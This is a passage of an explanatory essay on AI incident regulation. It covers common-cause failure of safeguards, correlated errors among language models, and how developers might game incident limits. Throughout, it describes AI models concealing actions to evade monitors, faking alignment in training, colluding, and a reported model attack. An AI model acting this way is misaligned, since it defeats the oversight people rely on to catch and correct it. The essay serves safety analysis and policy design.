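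Ghanem uses the term "shared generative substrate" for what models have in common, such as training data, base model, training method and tools. Buying a model from a different company changes only some of these, because many companies train on the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. It found that at least 62 percent of the programs had flaws and that all nine models made broadly the same errors.

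Every copy of a piece of software also has the same flaws. Unlike employees, who make different mistakes, ten thousand copies of an AI agent may all follow the same malicious instruction. If the companies running those agents also use the same model to monitor them, the instruction may get past the monitor too.

Attackers can choose a time when the response is weak, such as a public holiday. They can also disable part of the response before anyone knows that an incident has begun, for example by deleting a company's backups before encrypting its files. A company that estimated q from accidental failures would then get much too low a figure, because accidental failures aren't planned to defeat the response.

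A model that conceals what it is doing can start an incident and delay its detection. A large company can defend itself well against spies by having a random colleague check each risky change, because very few employees are spies. This check works poorly if the employees are copies of one model, because when one copy has learned to conceal its actions, the others probably have too.

The shared cause can also be an honest mistake. Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation led to its attack and would also have got it past Anthropic's new monitor.

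### The beta-factor model

Suppose that a company has three safeguards, namely a monitor, an automatic cut-off and a response team, and that each fails in 10 percent of incidents. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for common-cause failure, meaning the failure of several safeguards at once for one underlying reason. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β (the Greek letter beta) of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. The rest are independent. If β is 5 percent, the shared cause strikes in 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of incidents, and each safeguard fails on its own in 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The chance that all three fail is then:

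0.005 + 0.095³ ≈ 0.006

That is about 6 in 1,000, six times the figure for fully independent safeguards, even though 95 percent of each safeguard's failures are independent of the others. Most of the risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce the risk from 5.9 to 5.1 in 1,000, while halving β would reduce it to 3.4. It may therefore be better to give one safeguard its own power supply, login system or base model than to add another that shares these with the rest.

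Engineers can estimate β from failure records. If 10 of 200 recorded generator failures had a shared cause, β is about 5 percent. Nobody has comparable records for AI safeguards, so their β is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. All three safeguards would fail together about 2 times in 1,000 if β were 1 percent, and about 30 times in 1,000 if it were 30 percent.

The model also crudely assumes that a shared cause always disables every safeguard. A network failure might stop the monitor and the automatic cut-off but leave the response team able to pull out a cable. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of underestimating shared causes. Grand Gulf, a plant in Mississippi, had a third emergency generator that differed from the other two in design and location, so the NRC's analysts ignored common causes that might disable all three. That seems reasonable for a manufacturing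 defect, but less so for a large flood.

### Do alignment techniques fail independently?

AI developers often say that they rely on defence in depth, so it matters whether their layers share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten would fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always failed together. Even with a β of 5 percent, all ten would fail about 1 time in 200.

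Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards answers they would rate highly.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** an AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
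- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and change them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed kind of system explains and predicts things but doesn't pursue goals.

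They then ask which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of the technique | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
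| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

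Iterated amplification is marked unclear in two rows because the paper's table shows it as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says AI systems working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to today's models, but almost the same conditions could defeat all three. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share six of these conditions, and RLHF shares five of those. A developer that used all three would therefore get little more protection against these conditions than it would from one. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only condition that might defeat both is the last one. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that the two can be combined.

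A shared condition sets a minimum risk that extra layers can't reduce. If there is a 2 percent chance that models learn early to fake good behaviour, and faking would defeat every technique in use, the chance of failure is at least 2 percent however many of these techniques a developer adds. Dung and Mai don't estimate such probabilities, so their table can't provide a β. They call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in the table rest on fairly short arguments.

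All seven techniques are forms of prevention. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring and other measures that limit harm from a misaligned model, though they consider these measures promising, partly because they work so differently from the seven. Their analysis therefore leaves out the causes that matter most for paired limits, those that both start an incident and defeat the response. Faking good behaviour may well be one of these causes, since a model that has fooled its trainers may also fool its monitors.

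### What if an intelligent adversary chooses the failures?

Foom, an online magazine, reported on the paper, and a reader replied that such analysis doesn't matter against an intelligent adversary. An adversary can find the weaknesses in three safeguards and exploit them all at once, even if those weaknesses are unrelated. The reader also worried that borrowing methods from fields without adversaries would make current techniques look suitable for much more powerful systems. The article's author accepted the criticism.

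The objection is right about the arithmetic. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance each month of finding a way around each of three safeguards. After a year, the attacker has a 72 percent chance of having found a way around any one of them and a 37 percent chance of having found a way around all three. The attacker can then use all three together. A developer who multiplied the three 10 percent chances and claimed a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

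Shared weaknesses still matter in the same example. If one trick defeated all three safeguards, the attacker would have to find only that trick, and the chance of success after a year would be 72 percent instead of 37 percent. Separate weaknesses also require more searching, which gives defenders more chances to notice the attacker and repair the safeguards. Dung and Mai's analysis is therefore useful for finding the easiest attacks, but not for estimating how likely a determined attack is to succeed.

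This reply depends on the search being difficult. If an AI system could find all three weaknesses in an afternoon without setting off an alarm, having different safeguards would hardly help. The reply is most convincing when the attackers are humans or AI systems not much more capable than the defenders.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

If one language model monitors another, a mistake that both make can start an incident and let it continue. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from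 different companies. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate less accurate models because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Some of this agreement may only show that certain wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this by checking how strongly other models tended toward the same wrong answer on each question. The study tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. It also measured how different two models' writing was by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their answers together. The excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. The relationship was fairly weak, so a developer couldn't rely on this measure alone to choose an independent monitor.

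Taking a vote among several models doesn't always help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of models on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but correct answers were often outvoted.

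AI models also make similar errors when they forecast. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three well-known models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A response team that asked all three models how an incident would develop might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Comparing models in pairs can also hide how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 10 of 100 incidents, and each pair fails together in one. These figures would be the same whether all three safeguards failed in a single incident or each pair failed in a different incident while the third safeguard worked.

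Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found this kind of hidden risk in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent. Still, a regulator who wanted to know how often every safeguard fails at once would do better to measure it directly than to estimate it from pairs.

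Redundancy can help a good deal even when errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote software for the same missile-defence task. AI coding agents wrote 48 programs that passed a first screening, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. But when the researchers combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

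None of these experiments tested safeguards during an attack, and models may agree more on exam questions than on whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious. Ghanem proposes measuring shared failure more directly by dividing a checker's miss rate on flaws that a particular model produces by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If a monitor misses 30 percent of one agent's harmful actions but only 10 percent of comparable actions planted by people, the ratio is 3. Anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the number of missed actions by a factor of three. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet directly measured whether models that write, defend and attack software all fail together.

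### Many incidents at once

A shared cause can defeat the response just by starting too many incidents at once. Suppose 1,000 incidents begin in a normal year, or about three a day, and response teams can handle 10 a day. A handled incident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, while an unhandled one has a 1 in 10 chance. If the incidents are spread out, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 a year.

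Suppose that once a decade, someone exploits a flaw in a widely used agent and 100 of that year's 1,000 incidents begin on one day. The teams handle 10 of them and can't get to the other 90, of which about 9 become catastrophes. That year has no more incidents than usual but about 90 times as many catastrophes. Over the decade, the average is about one catastrophe a year, ten times the rate in the nine normal years.

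A yearly limit on λ would not reveal this danger, because λ never changed. The average q for nine years would look excellent, and the response teams would seem to have more than three times the capacity they needed. Companies often plan to borrow help from one another or from the same few security firms, which works when one company is in trouble but not when all of them are.

Grouping incidents can make this harder to see. If a regulator counts events with one origin as one incident, the 100 break-ins become a single incident and λ falls to 901 in the worst year. Grouping is still sensible for adding up the damage, but the regulator should also record how many sites needed help on the busiest day. A separate rule could then require developers and their customers to be able to respond to, for example, 100 sites within 24 hours.

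### Separate limits for different causes

The most direct remedy is to calculate λ and q separately for each type of cause, much as the NRC estimated containment failure separately for earthquakes, fires and accidents that begin inside a plant. In the example with 990 ordinary and 10 shared-cause incidents, both types would pass a 1 percent limit on the average q. If the same limit applied to each type separately, q for the shared-cause incidents would be 50 times the limit.

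Separate limits are also less likely to punish a developer for preventing incidents. If a new safeguard prevented 900 of the ordinary incidents, the average q would rise from 0.6 percent to about 5 percent, even though slightly fewer catastrophes would occur. The developer would look no worse under separate limits, because the figures for the two types would stay at 0.1 and 50 percent.

Developers could try to evade separate limits by putting dangerous incidents in a lenient category. A regulator could discourage this by putting every unexplained incident in the strictest category until investigators found its cause. Small categories also contain little data. With 10 shared-cause incidents a year, a regulator would need about 30 years without a catastrophe to show that their q, the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe, was below 1 percent.

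For the worst category, in which one cause disables all the safeguards, it may be better to treat every incident as a catastrophe and limit only how often incidents begin, as with a superhuman system that nobody could stop. This is probably too strict for some incidents, but a developer could move them to a more lenient category by showing that at least one safeguard would still work.

To show this, the developer would have to test the response under the conditions that start incidents. Suppose a company's staff contain 99 of 100 simulated intrusions on a normal working day, but only 70 of 100 when the network is down and they can't use their AI tools. Then q for an attack that disables the network is closer to 30 percent than to 1 percent, even before counting incidents that start elsewhere at the same time. Some drills should take place on holidays without warning, and some should involve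 many sites at once.

People who check an AI system's work should also reach their own judgement before they see an AI monitor's conclusion. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. For some kinds of flaw, ordinary software that applies fixed rules can check the work without sharing a language model's mistakes.

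## How would the two targets change what developers do?

A developer can meet a limit by making its AI safer or by changing what it counts, and the second is often easier. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 to 2. One statement was that thresholds can be subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The average rating for that statement was 1.20, so most of the experts apparently expect some gaming.

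### How to meet each limit cheaply

The simplest way for a developer to lower its recorded incident frequency (λ) is to stop looking for incidents. Anthropic found its 2026 intrusions by searching its own test records, so a limit on λ would have made it look worse than a less careful competitor that never searched and had nothing to report. A developer could also define incidents narrowly, such as by counting an intrusion only if the victim complains, or not report the incidents it finds.

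People can get into the habit of not looking for problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how Japan governed nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. That research found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

A limit on λ could also make AI systems worse. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the AI risk research institute MIRI, a former ExxonMobil engineer warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may also make it better at deceiving. If a developer trained a model until its monitor stopped raising alarms, the recorded λ would fall because some incidents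 would have stopped, but others might only have become hidden.

A limit on the escalation share (q) creates the opposite incentive, to report more trivial incidents. If 10 of 10,000 incidents become catastrophes, q is 0.1 percent. If the developer reports another 90,000 trivial incidents, such as coding agents creating files nobody asked for, q falls to 0.01 percent without making anyone safer. Even an honest developer might be tempted to let harmless incidents happen, because preventing them raises q. A developer could also argue that its model didn't contribute to some of the catastrophes. If it won that argument for 5 of the 10, q would halve and λ would hardly change.

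### Does each limit guard against cheating on the other?

It does to some extent. Hiding minor incidents lowers λ but raises q, and adding trivial ones lowers q but raises λ. Suppose a regulator allows each developer 20,000 incidents a year and a q of 0.1 percent, and that catastrophes are too big to hide:

| True incidents | Catastrophes | True q | Number of reports that would meet both limits |
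|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10 | 0.02% | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 30 | 0.15% | None |

The developer with 50,000 incidents can pass by leaving out at least 30,000 of them, and the one with 2,000 can pass by adding at least 8,000 trivial ones. Both could report 15,000, and the regulator couldn't tell them apart, although one has 25 times as many incidents as the other. The developer with 30 catastrophes fails however many incidents it reports, because it would need to report at least 30,000 to meet the limit on q, which is more than the 20,000 allowed.

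A developer that controls its own incident count can meet both limits whenever it has no more than 20 catastrophes a year, because 20 is 0.1 percent of 20,000. The two limits then achieve no more than a single limit of 20 catastrophes a year. They add to that only if someone else does the counting or if cheating on this scale is hard. It may well be, because hiding 30,000 incidents would involve many employees, any of whom might talk.

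In most years, though, a developer will probably have no catastrophes, so its recorded q will be zero however many incidents the developer hides. Scoring near misses, as the NRC does, would give an estimate above zero, but then hiding one serious near miss would help the developer meet both limits. In the earlier example of 1,000 scored incidents, leaving out the worst one would lower λ by 0.1 percent and the estimated q by 84 percent. Other developers would also not hear about the incident they could probably learn most from.

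### Do fewer small incidents mean fewer disasters?

Even a developer that honestly reduces λ may not reduce the number of catastrophes. Safety specialists in other industries have argued about this since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, analysed about 50,000 incidents. He concluded that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury.

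Many managers took the triangle to mean that reducing minor injuries would reduce deaths in proportion. If something similar were true of AI, q would be roughly constant (1 in 330, using Heinrich's figures). A limit on λ would then also limit catastrophes, so a limit on q would be redundant.

The ratio rests on weak evidence. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety writer Fred Manuele objects that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why, and that his original files no longer exist. Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, told the magazine that the hazards that killed people there had nothing to do with those that caused sprains and strains. Senior managers were hard to convince because they believed in the triangle. Onwuka (2020) describes a study in Chile that found no statistically valid relationship between major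 and minor accidents in any industrial sector.

The evidence is better for a looser version of the idea. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, studied more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines must report deaths, injuries, and events such as roof falls and fires that hurt nobody. The number of less serious incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Whether the effect shrank steadily as the incidents became milder, as the triangle implies, depended on how they graded severity.

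This doesn't prove that preventing minor incidents saves lives. A badly run mine may have more sprains and more deaths because its managers neglect safety in general, and a campaign against sprains alone might leave the deadly hazards in place. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that minor incidents can predict later deaths, with significant caveats, but it used the same government databases, so it isn't independent confirmation.

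Airlines gave a different result. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. They measured the risk of death as the chance that a passenger who picked a flight at random would die on it. If airlines with fewer nonfatal events were safer, the correlation between the two rates would be positive. It was negative for every kind of event:

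| Nonfatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Serious accidents had the most negative correlation with deaths, even though they might seem the best guide to them. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled while passengers' risk of death fell to a third, so the risk of death per reported event fell to about a sixth. An official who watched only the number of incidents would have thought that flying was becoming more dangerous.

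But these correlations may be mostly noise. From 1987 to 1996, America's long-established national airlines had only 15 accidents in which passengers died, and Barnett and Wang found no statistically significant difference in risk between those airlines. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If an airline's record of deaths is largely luck, no measure of minor incidents could correlate closely with it. So the study gives little reason to think that fewer incidents make an airline more dangerous, but it suggests that regulators couldn't have used incident rates to find the safest airline. Barnett and Wang still thought safety professionals should study every nonfatal event to prevent similar ones.

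The March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows what can happen when managers watch the wrong small events. Workers overfilled a tower while starting up a unit, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and ignited. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the CSB, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, says that 15 people died, 180 were injured and financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion. The financial losses alone would make this a catastrophe under the $1 billion threshold in several AI frameworks.

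The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, distinguished personal safety (slips, falls and vehicle accidents) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions). Before the accident, BP had mainly used injury rates to judge both. Those rates were improving, which gave the company a "false sense of confidence" about explosions. BP did track some measures of process safety, but apparently it didn't understand or accept what they indicated. It also combined figures from several refineries in reports to senior managers, which made it harder for them to spot a refinery that was doing badly.

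The federal workplace safety agency made a similar mistake. A Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigator quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* said the agency focused on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rare disasters. It had carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998.

The Panel studied one company after a disaster and wasn't asked to find the disaster's cause, so we can't learn from its report how often danger grows while injury rates fall. But the report suggests why the mines and General Motors gave different results. A small incident is better evidence about the risk of a disaster if it could have been the disaster's first stage. A leak or an overfilled tower can lead to an explosion, unlike a sprained ankle. At Texas City, the small events worth counting were earlier incidents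 involving the vent systems and earlier startup problems with the tower involved in the disaster, which the CSB's report covers in an appendix.

If λ mostly counted chatbots lying to users, it might be as poor a guide to catastrophes as BP's injury rate was to explosions. An agent entering a company's systems without permission is more like a leak than an injury. The Panel advised BP to use leading indicators, which show the condition of safeguards before anything goes wrong, alongside lagging ones, which count what has already gone wrong. A regulator could also do this for AI. Its leading indicators might include the share of agents' actions that a monitor covers and the time since anyone last tested the emergency cut-off.

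### Credit and blame for how far incidents spread

Developers have a lot of influence over how incidents begin, because they train and test the models and decide which safeguards to add. They can also limit some of the harm afterwards, such as by cutting off a customer's access. But how far an incident spreads depends largely on hospitals, governments and the companies that run networks.

Reactor regulators avoided most of this problem by ending the measurement at the containment building, which the operator owns. An AI regulator could similarly limit the share of incidents that a developer fails to contain with its own tools within, for example, an hour. The developer's result would then not depend on how well hospitals respond. Developers have no such tools for models that people download, so nearly all of those models' incidents would count as uncontained. This may be fair, because the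 developer chose to give up control, but a strict limit would effectively ban capable downloadable models.

If the regulator used the full q instead, public spending would affect whether a developer passed. Suppose a developer has 1,000 incidents a year and a q of 1 in 10,000, which works out to one catastrophe per decade. The government then halves q by spending $5 billion on emergency services and offline backups. Under a single limit of one catastrophe per decade, the developer could let its incidents double to 2,000 a year, and catastrophes would be as frequent as before the spending. Paired limits have the advantage of preventing this. With incidents also limited to 1,000 a year, the spending would halve the number of catastrophes.

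But the developer could still respond to the lower q by spending less on its own monitoring. A regulator could prevent this by giving credit only for resilience that the developer pays for or brings about, for example by funding DNA screening or requiring customers to keep offline backups. Without any credit, developers would have less reason to pay for such measures, even where they were the cheapest way to save lives.

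Blame is harder to assign when public resilience gets worse. If a government closes a disease-monitoring programme and q doubles, a developer might exceed its limit without changing anything. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise stay responsible when someone misuses their systems. That principle clearly covers a developer that lets criminals steal a model, but it covers a closed monitoring programme much less clearly. One compromise would be to judge a model by conditions at its release and then give the developer, say, six months to adjust if conditions get worse. A developer that kept selling an unchanged model after that would know the risk it was taking.

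### Dividing a limit for society among developers

A society-wide limit on λ has to become a limit for each company, or nobody is responsible for meeting it. If ten developers shared one limit, a developer that prevented an incident would pay the whole cost and get a tenth of the benefit. Anthropic gave a related reason for dropping its promise to reduce risk regardless of what its competitors did.

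There doesn't seem to be a detailed proposal for dividing such a limit among AI developers, but the obvious options have different effects. Suppose society allows 1,000 incidents a year. One large developer has 7 billion uses a year, and three small ones have 1 billion each:

| Rule | Large developer | Each small developer | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 250, or 1 in 28 million uses | 250, or 1 in 4 million uses | Splitting a company in two |
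| Shares by use | 700, or 1 in 10 million uses | 100, or 1 in 10 million uses | Inflating the number of uses |
| Shares by past incidents | More if its record was bad | More if its record was bad | Having many incidents before the rule starts |
| Auction | As many as it buys | As many as it buys | Having more money than competitors |

Shares by use seem fairest, but a developer's share shrinks when a new developer enters the market or a competitor grows faster. A developer could therefore exceed its limit because a competitor grew. The regulator could reduce this problem by setting the shares a year ahead.

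Auctioning permits would keep incidents within the total at the lowest cost, as with pollution permits, because the developers that find prevention most expensive would buy the most. But unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, AI incidents are not interchangeable. The same permit could cover a wrongly deleted folder at one company or an intrusion into a bank at another. A rich developer might also buy most of the permits to keep its competitors out.

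A limit on q is easier to apply to many developers because the regulator can give them all the same one. If each keeps q below 1 percent, q for all of them together is also below 1 percent. A limit on catastrophe frequency is easy to divide among developers, but it is almost impossible to check whether each is keeping to its share. If society allows one catastrophe per century and there are ten developers, each may cause one per thousand years. A few years without a catastrophe wouldn't show whether a developer was meeting that limit, and a single catastrophe would use up everyone's allowance for a century.

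Some incidents will involve more than one developer, such as when one company's model writes a flaw into a program and another company's model exploits it. The regulator should count such an incident once in the total for society, but it could count the incident in full against both companies, because splitting it between them would give each less reason to prevent it.

### Which remedies would help?

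Fixed definitions are the most direct way to stop a developer from narrowing what it counts as an incident. Ortega proposes that before releasing a model, a developer write a "national security case", a safety case about threats to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would then be an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws. If the model did help such a person, the developer would have to report the incident even if the attack failed.

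Counting the events that show a developer was wrong works well for learning, but less well for a limit on λ. A developer that made bold, precise claims would have more incidents than one that made vague claims, so the limit would give developers a reason to be vague. The regulator would therefore need to apply the same list of claims or events to every developer.

Someone outside the company should also do the counting. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored 1.56, the highest of the 98 statements. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds came second, at 1.54. The experts also worried that companies would downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They favoured checks by accredited third parties (1.28) over checks by governments (0.89) or by the companies themselves (0.79).

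The 2024 survey had responses from 166 of the 379 experts invited. It included no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. Respondents supported using third parties, but the survey doesn't establish who should pay them. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to find few incidents. The regulator could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee on all developers. BP had relied on internal auditors, and the Panel found that they mainly checked whether refineries met legal requirements, not whether the safety systems worked.

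Auditors will still miss things that employees know about. American aviation has a confidential reporting programme for this purpose. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar programme for AI could collect reports of near misses from engineers who would be afraid to speak openly.

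A regulator shouldn't use the number of confidential reports to enforce a limit on λ. The number depends on how willing people are to report, and they will be less willing if each report counts against their employer. It would be better to learn about causes from the reports and estimate λ from independent audits. Developers would still have to report serious incidents through the ordinary channel. Otherwise, they could move their worst cases into the confidential one.

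Penalties can also make honesty cheaper than hiding. Suppose that exceeding the limit costs a developer $50 million, and that a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of coming to light. The penalty for hiding it must then exceed:

$50 million / 0.2 = $250 million

If better audits raise the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a penalty of just over $100 million is enough. The regulator could also reduce what a company loses by being honest, for instance by responding to a breach with extra audits and a repair deadline instead of a fine. But if a breach delays the release of a model worth $1 billion to the company, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $5 billion at a 20 percent chance of discovery. If breaches have no unwelcome consequences at all, the limit only works as a reporting requirement.

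Penalties for concealment also miss a developer that never looked for incidents, because it has nothing to conceal. Kierans and colleagues describe an American case from 1932 in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. This was common at the time, but the court still found that the owner had breached the duty of care, because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. Searching records for signs of an intrusion probably costs little compared with a catastrophe too, so a regulator could require it even if most companies don't do it. The regulator should also treat a developer leniently if the search turns up old incidents and the developer reports them quickly.

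Liability could make developers care about near misses. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes liability rules, modelled on those for nuclear power, for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable for harm to others, up to a cap, even if it hadn't been careless. Developers would also have to buy insurance, because a company that can't pay for a huge loss has little financial reason to worry about it.

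Suppose an agent gets into a payment network and does $2 million of damage, but had a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion. The developer would owe only the $2 million, although the expected loss was about $100 million. Liability for the actual damage is therefore a weak deterrent. The developer's insurer has more reason to care about the $10 billion, up to the limit of its cover, and could raise the premium or insist on better monitoring. But the harm could exceed a cap on liability, and the insurer may ignore losses beyond that cap.

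A developer that expects a higher premium also has a reason to hide near misses from its insurer. To discourage this, the insurance contract could let the insurer refuse to reimburse a developer that hid an earlier incident, as long as the insurer still paid the victims. Developers and insurers would also argue about which events "easily could have" become catastrophes. A regulator could prevent some of these arguments by setting a minimum probability, as the NRC does for significant precursors.
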